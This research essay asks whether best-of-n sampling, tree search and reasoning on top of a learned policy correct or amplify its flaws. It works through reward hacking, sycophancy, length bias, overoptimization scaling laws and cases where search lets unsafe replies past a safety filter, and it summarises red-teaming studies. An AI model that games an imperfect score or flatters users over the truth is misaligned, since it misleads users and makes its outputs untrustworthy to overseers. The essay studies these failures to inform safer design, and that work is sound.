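# Does Search on Top of a Learned Policy Amplify or Correct Its Flaws?

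## The policy, the search and the score

Many AI systems use extra computation when they run, either to choose among several possible outputs from a trained model or to build on them, rather than acting on the first output. This extra computation is called search. Designers add search because they expect it to produce better outputs, but it may not remove the model's bad tendencies and may make some of them worse.

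A chatbot can answer a question by drafting 16 replies, having another model score each one, and sending the reply with the highest score. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) uses the same method in its experiments. Language models wrote 16 responses to every test prompt, and the researchers kept the top-scoring one, repeating the selection with 20 different scoring models.

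The policy is the language model that writes the drafts. A policy assigns a probability to each possible action or answer. The model writes each draft by sampling at random from those probabilities, so the sixteen drafts differ. Researchers often call the policy the prior when a search starts from its probabilities. The search here is drafting sixteen replies and keeping one.

The score is the quantity the search is designed to maximize. In the chatbot it comes from a reward model, which developers train on comparisons between replies to predict which reply people would prefer. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (2026) also uses the term "reward model" for models that measure whether a solution to a mathematics or coding task is correct. A score can also be a test result or a count of votes.

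The true objective is what the designers want, such as replies that are accurate and useful to the person asking. The score only approximates it. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* explains that finding out whether a reply is helpful or factually accurate takes careful human checking, so developers train a model to predict the human verdict and optimize the prediction instead.

Sriraman and Block (2026) point out in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that people usually supply only comparisons between open-ended replies, and that a true numerical reward behind those comparisons may not exist. They instead measure success by win rate, which is how often the chosen reply beats a reference reply, with ties counting half. Success is easier to define in mathematics and programming, since a proof, for example, either passes a checker or fails.

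### Three forms of search

The chatbot uses a method called best-of-n, which draws n answers from the policy and outputs the one with the highest score. The score comes from a separate reward model, which designers can replace without changing the language model. Only the ranking of the answers matters, so doubling every score would not change the output.

Tree search suits problems that unfold in steps, such as board games. The program simulates sequences of moves and replies, using the policy to guide which branches it explores. It scores the positions it reaches with a value function, a learned estimate of how well things will go from there. *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, by Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues, analyzes MuZero, a DeepMind program in which a single trained model supplies both the policy and the value estimates.

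Extended reasoning fits the scheme less neatly. *Think Before You Lie* (Yuan, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2026) defines reasoning as text that a language model writes for itself before its final answer. The same model proposes a line of thought and judges whether it is sound, so there is usually no separate score to inspect.

The forms can also be combined. Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, sort methods by what they alter. A model that revises its own earlier attempt changes the proposals. A system that samples many answers and picks one with a verifier (a program or model that judges whether an answer, or a step towards it, is correct) changes only the choice among proposals. A designer can do both, for instance by drawing several chains of revisions and letting a verifier choose.

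### Where a flaw can lie

A flaw is a tendency of the policy, or an error in the score, that makes outputs worse by the true objective. The simplest kind is a bad proposal. Suppose the language model invents a citation in one draft out of five. If the reward model gives those drafts lower scores, the search can choose from the many drafts without invented citations.

A policy can also fail by almost never proposing the good answer. If the right reply has a probability of one in 1,000, sixteen drafts will include it about 1.6% of the time, and even a perfect reward model can only choose among the drafts it is given. How well a policy's proposals include good answers is called coverage. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) measure it in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* by comparing the actual policy with a better one. They divide each answer's probability under the better policy by its probability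 under the actual policy, then average over the better policy's answers. If the better policy always gives the one-in-1,000 reply, the result is 1,000. A large number means that the actual policy rarely proposes good answers, so a search by sampling will need many draws.

The score can also be wrong, since the reward model may give high marks to something people would not want on reflection. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes long, confident-sounding replies that score well without being more helpful, and preference data that put too much weight on being supportive and too little on being accurate. A reward model trained on such data will tend to overrate flattery.

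How much harm a scoring error does depends on which answers it affects. Huang and colleagues measure the quality of a reward model by its average squared error on answers drawn from the policy, but this average can hide a rare, large error. For example, a reward model that scores from 0 to 1 might be exactly right except on one worthless reply in 10,000, which it scores 1 instead of 0. Its average squared error is only 0.0001. A search through 16 drafts will hardly ever include such a reply. A search through 10,000 drafts has a 63% chance of including at least one, and will then select a worthless reply unless another draft also scores 1.

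The policy, the search and the score are separate in principle, but in practice two of them can share the same flaw. For example, developers commonly train chatbots to produce replies that a reward model scores highly. If they then use a similar reward model to choose among the chatbot's drafts, the policy may already tend to flatter users, and the score may also favour flattery.

### Correcting and amplifying

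Search corrects a flaw if a policy's outputs show it less often with search than without it on the same inputs, and amplifies the flaw if they show it more often. For example, if a policy invents citations in 20% of its replies alone and in 5% with search, the search has corrected most of the problem, though not all of it. Yuan and colleagues make a similar comparison in their experiments on honesty, recording which option a model favours right after reading a dilemma and again after deliberating.

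An average measure of quality cannot replace this comparison. In an invented example, the chatbot's policy produces only three kinds of reply. Plain correct replies are best, correct replies padded with flattery are less good, and wrong replies are worthless. The reward model gives wrong replies low scores, but it scores flattering correct replies slightly higher than plain ones.

| Kind of reply | True quality | Score | Share of drafts | Share of replies sent, best of 16 |
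|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 0 | 1 | 50% | under 0.01% |
| Correct, plain | 10 | 5 | 40% | 19% |
| Correct, flattering | 7 | 6 | 10% | 81% |

The system sends a flattering reply whenever at least one of the sixteen drafts flatters. The chance that none does is 0.9^16, or about 19%, so flattery rises from 10% of replies to about 81%. Average true quality still rises from 4.7 to 7.6, and wrong answers almost disappear. A developer who tracked only the average would see a clear success and miss the increase in flattery. The average improved because removing a common and serious flaw raised quality more than spreading a milder one lowered it. The average would have been the same if the flattering replies had been dangerous in some rare circumstance that the quality ratings did not capture.

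### Distance and pressure

KL divergence is the usual measure of how far a search has moved the outputs as a whole. It is based on the ratio of each output's probability after search to its probability under the policy alone. The KL divergence is the average of the natural logarithms of these ratios over the outputs that the system gives after search. It is measured in nats, and one nat corresponds to a factor of about 2.7. A divergence of zero means that the search has changed nothing. In the invented case above, the divergence is about 1.6 nats, counting only the three kinds of reply.

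OpenAI treats KL divergence as a measure of how much optimization has taken place. In its simple example, a system keeps drawing answers until one falls within a chosen set, and the divergence is the negative logarithm of the probability that a single draw falls in that set. Waiting for a one-in-100 answer therefore gives a divergence of about 4.6 nats. Researchers often call this "KL distance", although, as Lambert notes, it is not a distance in the mathematical sense. The divergence of search from the policy is large when search puts much of its weight on outputs to which the policy gave low probability. It doesn't measure whether the change was an improvement, so a search that selects correct proofs can have the same divergence as one that selects flattery.

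Goodhart's law describes what tends to go wrong as the number rises. Its popular wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Charles Goodhart's original remark, from 1975, was about statistical regularities, which he expected to break down once someone put pressure on them for purposes of control. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a work on the theory of agents that are part of the world they act in, describes the law as an effect that amplifies misspecification, meaning any gap between the stated goal and the intended one.

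Following David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, *Embedded Agency* distinguishes four mechanisms behind Goodhart's law: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. Regressional Goodhart requires only an imperfect correlation between the measure and the goal. A coach who drafts basketball players by height alone will get a decent team, since height and ability are correlated, but the tallest candidate is seldom the best player. Extremal Goodhart is more abrupt. It occurs when strong selection picks cases outside the range in which the measure and the goal were correlated, where they may be related quite differently. Longer replies may well be more thorough within the ordinary range, but in the longest replies a language model could write, most of the length is probably padding. Tests with mild selection can miss this problem because it appears only under strong selection.

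### Two expectations

Some researchers expect search to correct a policy's flaws. In *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017) use a distinction from psychology, comparing a neural network that picks moves without looking ahead to fast, automatic intuition, and tree search to slow, deliberate reasoning. They write that search finds improvements on the network's first suggestions as it proceeds, "just as human players can correct inaccurate intuitions through lookahead." For example, a policy may favour a capture that looks natural but loses the game three moves later, and search can find the loss by examining the moves that follow.

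A related argument for language models starts from Lambert's observation that both people and AI models can tell a good answer from a bad one far more easily than they can write a good one. If that holds for the reward model, a policy that often makes mistakes can still produce good outputs, as long as it sometimes gets things right.

The contrary expectation, that search amplifies flaws, rests on errors in the score. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, treats best-of-n as a random search for a response with a high reward. If the reward model is flawed, taking the top-scoring response can worsen reward hacking, in which responses earn high scores without being any better, and a larger n makes such responses easier to find. Each score combines a response's real quality with some error, and picking the highest score selects for both. Once several responses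 are about as good as the policy can produce, their scores differ mostly by error, so further search selects for more error.

Both expectations can hold at once, as the table shows for a single chatbot, but they rest on different assumptions about the score. The hopeful argument assumes that the score contains information the policy lacked when it made its first suggestion. In a board game, much of that information comes from the rules, which determine exactly what follows from a move. But the program usually cannot look ahead to the end of the game, so it evaluates the positions where it stops with a learned value function, which can be wrong. The worried argument assumes that the search can find outputs that the score overrates. This depends on how often the policy proposes such outputs and how many proposals the search examines.

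Extended reasoning is the hardest case to predict. A language model that reviews its own answer may catch an arithmetic error, because reworking the steps brings in something the quick answer left out. But if the answer rested on a false belief, the review will rest on it too, and further reasoning may only produce more justifications for the mistake.

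## How choosing the best of several samples changes the rate of a flaw

A short calculation shows whether best-of-n corrects or amplifies a flaw. It requires knowing how often the policy produces the flaw and where the flawed answers rank by score among all the policy's answers.

### How selection reweights the answers

Best-of-n uses only the ranking of answers, so an answer's rank can replace its score. The rank is usually expressed as the quantile F, the probability that a fresh draft scores no higher than the answer. The policy's median answer has F = 0.5, and an answer that outscores 99% of drafts has F = 0.99.

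Suppose the system draws n drafts independently. It outputs a particular answer if one draft is that answer and the other n − 1 all score no higher. The policy gives the answer a small probability p, and each of the other drafts scores no higher with probability F. Any of the n drafts could be the answer, so the system outputs it with probability close to n × p × F^(n−1). Best-of-n therefore makes the answer about n × F^(n−1) times as likely as it was under the policy alone.

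*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) derives the exact probability that a given answer wins, even when that answer is common. Each draft is that answer with probability p and scores no higher than it with probability F. The answer wins when all n drafts score no higher than it, which has probability F^n, except when they all score strictly lower, which has probability (F − p)^n. Its probability of winning is therefore F^n − (F − p)^n, which is almost exactly n·F^(n−1)·p when p is small.

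Choosing the best of 16 drafts makes the policy's highest-scoring answer 16 times as likely and an answer in the middle of the ranking about 2,000 times less likely. Answers above the 83rd percentile, about a sixth of the total, become more likely, and the rest become less likely. With 100 drafts, only the top 4.5% become more likely.

Since F is never more than 1, best-of-n multiplies the probability of any answer, or group of answers, by at most n. If 1% of a policy's drafts contain an invented citation, best-of-16 can't raise the rate above 16%, however flawed the scoring is. Quantilizers, which pick at random from the top-scoring fraction of answers, have a cap of this kind by design. Best-of-n also can't output an answer that the policy never proposes, good or bad, because a probability of zero stays at zero after multiplication.

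Both limits assume that the system draws drafts independently and that an answer's score doesn't depend on the other drafts. Majority voting breaks the second assumption because it scores an answer by how many drafts in the batch give that answer. A search that revises its best drafts and scores them again breaks the first because the revised drafts no longer come from the policy's original distribution.

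The reweighting also gives the KL divergence, which is the average of log(n·F^(n−1)) over the answers that the system outputs. This logarithm equals log n + (n − 1) log F. The winner's quantile, F, behaves like the largest of n random numbers between 0 and 1, and the logarithm of that largest number averages −1/n. The divergence is therefore log n − (n−1)/n. It is 1.8 nats for 16 drafts, 3.6 for 100 and 7.3 for 4,096, so adding one nat requires nearly three times as many drafts.

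This formula is exact when scores vary continuously and no two drafts tie. Beirami and colleagues proved that in general it is only an upper bound, although researchers had often treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a policy with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. As n grows, best-of-n soon picks the better output almost every time, and the divergence levels off at log 2, about 0.7 nats, while the formula keeps growing. They also showed that the error is at most 2n(n−1) times the probability of the policy's most likely output. The formula is close to exact for long replies, where any exact wording is very improbable, but it can be far off for yes-or-no answers.

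### A flaw in one draft out of a hundred

Suppose 1% of a medical chatbot's drafts recommend a dangerous dose, and the system draws 100 drafts for each question. On average, one of the hundred is dangerous. The search can make dangerous answers more or less common, depending on how the score ranks the dangerous drafts.

Suppose each draft independently has a 1% chance of being dangerous, and the system sends the highest-scoring of 100 drafts. If the score ranks dangerous drafts below all others, the system sends one only when all 100 are dangerous. The probability of that is 0.01^100, or one in 10^200, so for practical purposes the flaw is gone. If the score is unrelated to the flaw, the chosen draft is as likely to be dangerous as any other, and the rate stays at 1%. If the score ranks dangerous drafts above all others, the system sends one whenever the batch contains one, which happens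 with probability 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

| Drafts | Score ranks flawed answers last | Score ignores the flaw | Score ranks flawed answers first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 1% | 2% |
| 16 | effectively 0 | 1% | 15% |
| 100 | effectively 0 | 1% | 63% |
| 500 | effectively 0 | 1% | 99% |

Correction is much faster than amplification here because the flaw is rare. A second draft is enough to cut the rate by a factor of 100 with a good score, while it takes 69 drafts with a bad score to raise the rate to one half. If 99% of drafts were dangerous, a perfect score would still leave the flaw in about 37% of replies after 100 drafts, because all 100 drafts would be dangerous with probability 0.99^100.

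### When the flaw and the score are only partly related

Real scores rarely sort answers this cleanly. A reward model may score flattering replies somewhat higher on average, but with a lot of overlap with the scores of other replies. The new rate of the flaw is then the old rate multiplied by the average of n·F^(n−1) over the flawed answers. The flaw becomes more common if this average is above 1 and less common if it is below 1. Over all of the policy's answers, n·F^(n−1) averages exactly 1.

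*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) states the same result as a theorem. The change in the rate equals n times the covariance, over the policy's drafts, between having the flaw and F^(n−1). The covariance is positive when drafts with the flaw have a higher F^(n−1) on average than drafts without it. It is zero when either quantity never varies, so selection doesn't change the rate on a question where the policy always or never shows the flaw.

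If a flaw is only moderately related to the score, even very heavy search may raise its rate only moderately. Suppose again that 1% of drafts are flawed, and that these are spread evenly over the top half of the ranking. The rate of the flaw among the chosen drafts is then about 2%, whether the system draws 16 drafts or 16,000. If the flawed drafts are spread evenly over the top tenth instead, the rate approaches 10% as the number of drafts, n, grows. In general, a larger n means the winner comes from closer to the top of the ranking, so the rate of the flaw approaches its share among the very highest-scoring drafts.

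That share can differ sharply from what an average would suggest. Suppose that 1% of drafts are flawed, and that nine-tenths of the flawed drafts score below every sound draft while the remaining tenth score above every sound draft. Choosing the higher-scoring of two drafts lowers the rate of flawed outputs from 1% to about 0.2%. But the rate rises to 1.6% with 16 drafts, nearly 10% with 100, and 63% with 1,000. A developer who tested the system with only two or four drafts would wrongly conclude that the search corrects the flaw at full scale.

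In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) simulated a less artificial case, in which a safety filter discards most bad drafts but about one in 40 of the drafts that pass is unsafe. Safe drafts have a true quality of 0.8 and unsafe ones 0.2. The score is the true quality plus a random error, which is typically five times as large for unsafe drafts. Unsafe drafts score much lower on average, but their scores vary more, so nearly all of the very highest scores belong to them. When the number of drafts increased from one to 8,192, the share of outputs that were unsafe rose from 2.3% to 99.96%, and average true quality fell from about 0.79 to 0.20.

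They also proved, more generally, that if unsafe answers have the heavier upper tail, meaning that they increasingly dominate the highest scores, the rate of unsafe outputs approaches 100% as n grows. This can happen even when the average errors of both the filter and the score are arbitrarily small. The number of drafts needed is roughly one divided by the frequency of unsafe answers. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives conditions under which overall true quality also rises and then falls as n grows.

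### Harmful replies

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) reports a clear case of correction. Red teaming means looking for a model's weaknesses by deliberately trying to make it misbehave. The researchers recruited 324 crowdworkers, who made 38,961 attempts to get an AI assistant to say harmful things. Nearly 4,000 of these attempts were against a version that used best-of-n, which the researchers called rejection sampling.

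At each turn of the conversation, a language model instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless wrote 16 replies. A preference model ranked them by harmlessness, and the crowdworker saw the two ranked least harmful. The researchers had trained the preference model on earlier attacks, in which crowdworkers marked the more harmful of two replies, so it was designed to rank harmful replies last.

The crowdworkers rated their own success from 0 to 4. At all three model sizes, from 2.7 billion to 52 billion parameters, they had the least success against the version with rejection sampling. The same language model without the selection step was no harder to attack than a plain language model with almost no safety instructions, which suggests that most of the added resistance came from the selection. Ganguli and colleagues also measured harm with the preference model, but that evidence is weaker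 because the search had already picked replies that the preference model scored well. The crowdworkers' ratings don't have this problem, but people often disagreed about whether an attack had succeeded.

Some harmful replies still got through. The ranking may have been bad, or there may have been too few harmless drafts to choose from, since an attacker looks for questions that the policy nearly always answers badly. If an attack made 80% of drafts harmful, the crowdworker would see at least one harmful reply about 14% of the time even with a perfect ranking, because that is how often the batch would contain fewer than two harmless drafts.

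The selection that removed harmful replies may also have made evasive ones more common. Ganguli and colleagues had the impression that the replies were often harmless because they were evasive. They had trained the preference model to reward helpfulness as well, because a model can be harmless by refusing to help, but the selection apparently still favoured evasive replies. They did not measure how much more common these replies became.

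In 2026, Wachi and colleagues tested a different arrangement, with separate models for filtering out unsafe replies and choosing the best one. They took 714 harmful requests from standard test sets and generated 256 replies to each with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model from 2024. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, removed the replies it classified as unsafe. A reward model called Beaver then chose the best remaining reply, and another classifier checked whether that reply was unsafe.

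The share of unsafe replies among those that passed the filter rose from 9.1% with one draft to 13.4% with 256, so the search amplified the filter's mistakes. The researchers then replaced Beaver with a newer reward model, Skywork-Reward-V2, and kept the drafts, filter and final check the same. This time the share fell from 9.1% to 6.8%.

The reversal must come from the score, since nothing else had changed. Wachi and colleagues confirmed this by separating two ways an unsafe reply can be chosen. In the first, no safe reply passes the filter, which accounted for 1.6% of outputs at 256 drafts with either reward model. In the second, an unsafe reply outscores the best safe one, which happened in 11.7% of outputs with Beaver and 5.3% with Skywork. The fall with Skywork may not continue at larger n, since a few unsafe replies with extreme scores might appear only among thousands of drafts.

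### Flattery

The evidence on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, is mixed. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested the preference model that Anthropic had used to train Claude 2. They first examined the kind of data such a model learns from. In 15,000 comparisons between replies, agreement with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which reply people preferred, but truthfulness also made a reply more likely to win. A score trained on such data should therefore favor sycophancy in some ways and discourage it in others.

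The researchers then sampled 32 replies per prompt from a version of Claude 1.3 trained only to be helpful, and had the preference model choose among larger and larger subsets. This search corrected two forms of sycophancy relative to the policy alone. As the subsets grew, the chosen replies less often accepted a wrong answer that the user had suggested or repeated a user's mistake about who wrote a poem.

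Selecting replies with the original preference model corrected sycophancy less than it could have. For comparison, Sharma and colleagues built a "non-sycophantic" preference model by adding a short exchange before each conversation it scored, in which the user asks for truthful answers and the assistant agrees to give them. Selecting with this version consistently produced less sycophancy than with the original. The original preference model evidently ranked some sycophantic replies above truthful ones in the same batch.

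In a harder test of how much of the remaining sycophancy came from the score, the researchers collected 266 common misconceptions and instructed the helpful-only model to agree with them convincingly. The model wrote 4,096 replies for each misconception, and a few corrected the user anyway. Choosing among them with the Claude 2 preference model reduced sycophancy overall, but for the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the chosen replies were still sycophantic.

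An ideal score that always ranked truthful replies first would have left the rate at about 25%, because for that share of misconceptions the policy produced no truthful reply in 4,096 attempts. The remaining 50 percentage points arose because the score ranked untruthful replies above truthful ones that were available. The preference model's ranking of individual replies is consistent with this. For the hardest misconceptions, it scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a truthful reply with an explanation 45% of the time. Across all misconceptions, it scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time.

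More recent work by Shapira and colleagues helps to explain the mixed result for Claude 2. They added a user's mistaken belief to factual questions, for example by having the user suggest a wrong answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and scored them all with publicly available reward models. They then compared the scores within each prompt instead of averaging over all prompts. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing replies had the higher average score.

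The researchers then ran best-of-n with an ordinary instruction-trained model. As n grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where agreement had scored higher and fell on the others. An average over all prompts can therefore show a modest improvement while the search makes the problem worse on a third of them. The reward gap predicted whether sycophancy would rise or fall, even though it had been measured on replies from a different model. This suggests that developers could check for the problem before they deploy a search.

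Changing the score can also help. In *Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy*, Papadatos and Freedman (2024) trained a simple classifier to detect signs of sycophancy in a reward model's internal activity. They subtracted a penalty from the reward when the classifier detected these signs. Optimizing for the corrected reward made several open-source models less sycophantic.

### Length

Reward models have given higher scores to longer replies, regardless of content, since the first language models trained on human preferences. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that they still do.

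In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) measured how much unnecessary length comes from the score. They edited only the last layer of a reward model built on Mistral-7B. This layer turns the model's internal representation of a reply into a number, and the edit reduced the influence of features such as length, confidence and agreement with the user. They then used the original and edited versions to choose replies from the same drafts, and Claude Sonnet 5 judged whether each chosen reply was unnecessarily wordy.

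| Drafts | Qwen3-4B, original score | Qwen3-4B, edited score | Llama-3.2-3B, original score | Llama-3.2-3B, edited score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65% | 55% | 70% | 57% |
| 64 | 64% | 55% | 72% | 57% |
| 256 | 65% | 59% | 74% | 62% |

The edited score produced fewer wordy replies in every comparison, and the judged quality of the replies was about the same or slightly better. With 256 drafts from the Llama model, the average reply shrank from 267 words to 225. Adding drafts had a much smaller effect than changing the score. With the original score, going from 16 drafts to 256 raised the share of wordy replies by four percentage points for one policy and not at all for the other. This is expected if the flaw is only partly related to the score, because the rate then soon levels off. Liu and colleagues didn't report the same measurement for single drafts, so we can't tell how much wordiness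 choosing among the first 16 drafts had already added.

Corrections for a reward model's length bias differ in the lengths of the replies they favor. *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) compares the lengths of the replies that several reward models of about 7 billion parameters chose under best-of-n. The paper's own correction led to shorter choices than an uncorrected reward model or a simple length penalty. ODIN, an earlier method, also avoided the longest replies but mostly chose medium-length ones.

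*Reward Bias Substitution* cites evidence that two common ways of removing length bias also made reward models less accurate overall, and more than doubled their failures on questions where people wanted the longer answer. It also argues that correcting a single bias can redirect selection pressure towards others. A reward model may overrate confidence, agreement and invented supporting details as well as length. Once length no longer determines which draft is chosen, one of these may, so a developer who corrects a score for one flaw needs to measure the others again.

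## How far a learned reward can be pursued before quality falls

Best-of-n with a flawed reward model usually raises quality at first. With enough drafts, though, quality can fall while the model's score keeps rising, which researchers call overoptimization. How soon this happens depends mostly on the reward model and its training data.

### A reward model in place of people

Measuring overoptimization with human judges would be expensive, because it requires precise averages at many values of n. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the judges with a large reward model. This model had 6 billion parameters and came from OpenAI's work on InstructGPT, an early language model trained to follow instructions. The paper calls it the gold reward model and treats its scores as the true objective.

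The researchers used the gold reward model to label 100,000 pairs of replies, always marking the reply with the higher gold score as better. They trained smaller reward models, known as proxies, on 90% of these labels. The proxies had between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. For best-of-n, a 1.2-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 wrote the drafts and a proxy scored them. The gold reward model could score the same drafts, so the researchers could measure how further search affected the true objective.

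As n grew, the average gold reward of the chosen replies rose, peaked and then fell, while the proxy's score kept rising. Larger proxies and proxies trained on more comparisons reached higher gold rewards. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, but training four times on the same ones didn't.

One test prompt was a riddle: "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With 10 drafts, the proxy picked "A sponge". With 100, it picked a confused reply about tornadoes, which had a much higher proxy score but a much lower gold reward. With 30,000, it picked a reply about potholes, with a slightly higher gold reward than the sponge. The smooth rise and fall in gold reward appears only in averages over many prompts.

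The riddle also shows that the gold reward model makes mistakes, since it rated a pothole above the usual answer. The experiment measures the gap between the proxy and the gold reward model, but not the gap between the gold reward model and what people want. In an online discussion of the paper, Gao, posting as leogao, wrote that this second gap plausibly accounts for most of the difficulty of giving an AI system the right objective.

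### The curve for best-of-n

Gao and colleagues found a simple formula for the average gold reward. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the outputs after search and the policy's own outputs. For best-of-n, the gold reward is close to

R = d(α − βd),

where R is the gain over the policy alone, and α and β are constants that depend on the proxy. The first constant sets how fast quality rises at the start, and the second sets how fast the gains turn into losses.

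The researchers chose this formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 drafts, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n with up to 60,000 drafts, or about 10 nats, and the formula predicted the results well. This is stronger evidence for the formula than a good fit to existing data, because many curves that agree up to 6 nats would differ at 10 nats.

Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.25, which are illustrative values, not measured ones. The curve peaks where its slope, α − 2βd, is zero, at d = α/(2β) = 2. The gain there is α²/(4β) = 1, and it falls back to zero at d = α/β = 4. We can convert these distances into numbers of drafts with the formula for the KL divergence of best-of-n, log n − (n−1)/n.

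| Drafts | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 0.66 |
| 24 million | 16.0 | 4.00 | 0 |

In this example, 16 drafts already give 90% of the largest possible gain. Going past the peak reduces the gain only slightly at first, and 1,000 drafts still give 95% of the maximum. The decline looks slow because each further nat requires nearly three times as many drafts.

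With a worse proxy, quality peaks after far fewer drafts. If β doubles to 0.5 while α stays the same, the peak moves from about 150 drafts to about 6, and its height halves. The whole gain is gone by 150 drafts, the best number for the better proxy.

The peak is also not a safe limit for every flaw, since flattery, for example, can spread while average quality is still rising.

### A better policy with the same score

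Gao and colleagues provide the most informative result on whether search amplifies a policy's flaws. They compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters, using the same 12-million-parameter proxy reward model for both. The larger policy wrote better replies to begin with, so it gained less from optimization.

Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between the proxy's score and the gold reward was almost the same size, so the more capable policy didn't expose the proxy's errors sooner. A proxy with 3 billion parameters gave similar results. In this setup, then, the damage depended mainly on the score being optimized, and a better policy raised the starting point without making the proxy any safer to optimize.

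Two policy sizes are weak evidence for a general rule, and leogao called the finding "very preliminary". The result also concerns only average quality, so it doesn't show that both policies had the same flaws or that search made the same flaws more common in each.

### Reinforcement learning and the KL penalty

Developers can also use a reward model in reinforcement learning, which adjusts the policy's weights so that it produces high-scoring replies more often. This happens before anyone uses the system, so it is training rather than search, but it can exploit the same errors in the reward model. Gao and colleagues tested both methods against the same kind of proxy.

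For reinforcement learning, the gold reward followed a slightly different formula, R = d(α − β log d), with its own values of α and β. This curve falls more gradually after its peak, so reinforcement learning loses its whole gain at about 2.7 times the peak distance, compared with twice the peak distance for best-of-n.

Reinforcement learning also needed far more KL divergence than best-of-n to achieve the same gain. Best-of-n stays close to the policy because it only chooses among replies the policy already writes. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the policy left by the step before, and the divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of these changes affect the wording without affecting either reward, but they still add to the divergence. A KL divergence of 10 nats therefore represents a different amount of optimization in each method. At equal proxy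 scores, the two curves looked much more alike, though reinforcement learning reached a somewhat higher peak.

Developers often subtract a penalty from the reward that grows with the policy's KL divergence from its starting point, hoping to keep the policy where the reward model is reliable. In this experiment, the penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping training early. At a given divergence, policies trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores but no higher gold reward. Leogao later said that this result was sensitive to the training settings and that the team was less confident in it than in its other results.

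The formula also predicts that collecting fresh comparisons and retraining the proxy during reinforcement learning raises the final gold reward. If k rounds each cover an equal share of the total distance d, the gain is βd log k. This prediction assumes that α and β stay the same in every round, and Gao and colleagues didn't test it.

### Why quality can fall and not merely level off

Pursuing an imperfect score doesn't have to lower quality. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, gives a simple case in which the score equals the true reward plus a constant. Every score is wrong, but the ranking is right, so best-of-n works as well as it would with the true reward. Whether quality falls depends on how the errors relate to the replies that search favors.

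Random errors do more harm than a constant, but they needn't cause a fall either. Suppose each score is the reply's true reward, X, plus an independent error, Z, and both follow normal distributions. Gao and colleagues show that the real share of the apparent gain is

Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z)),

where Var is the variance. If the errors vary as much as the true reward does, half of the gain is real. For example, if true reward and error each have a standard deviation of 1, the best of 100 drafts scores about 3.5 points above average and is really about 1.8 points better. With more drafts, both numbers keep growing. This is regressional Goodhart, and it makes search disappointing without making it harmful.

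Gold reward did fall in the experiments, so the proxies' errors can't all have been of this kind. Gao and colleagues mostly blame extremal Goodhart, in which search reaches replies unlike those the proxy learned from. In other experiments, they had seen policies write very long answers even when people would have preferred short ones.

#### Heavy-tailed errors

Quality can also fall when errors are independent of it, if a few errors are enormous. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) studies heavy-tailed errors, meaning that the probability of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential. If true quality has much lighter tails, an extremely high score almost always comes from a huge error, and the reply that received it is about as good as one picked at random.

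Kwa and colleagues prove that if a system accepts only replies that score above a threshold, the average true quality of those replies returns to the policy's original average as the threshold keeps rising. Best-of-n with a very large n has nearly the same effect, though milder selection can improve quality.

Limiting the KL divergence from the original policy doesn't solve this problem. Suppose that once in a billion drafts, the policy writes a worthless reply that the learned reward scores at 1,000. Raising that reply's frequency to one in 1,000 adds about 1 point to the average score but only about 0.013 nats of KL divergence, far less than the 0.19 nats from choosing the better of two drafts. If the score distribution has a heavy enough tail, even rarer replies with even higher scores can raise the average by the same amount with less divergence. A policy can therefore have a very high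 average score and almost no KL divergence, yet be no better than the original.

Best-of-n can't make that change, because it can multiply a reply's probability by at most n. The example applies to methods such as reinforcement learning, which can adjust the probabilities more freely.

The two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, did not seem to have heavy-tailed scores. The scores looked roughly normal in most tests, including one on 16,000 passages from a chatbot, although the 7-billion-parameter model's scores on random text were harder to interpret. Kwa and colleagues also searched for text with very high scores. The highest-scoring text they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would have added about 13 nats of KL divergence, and doing so would hardly have changed the average score.

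#### Errors that depend on quality

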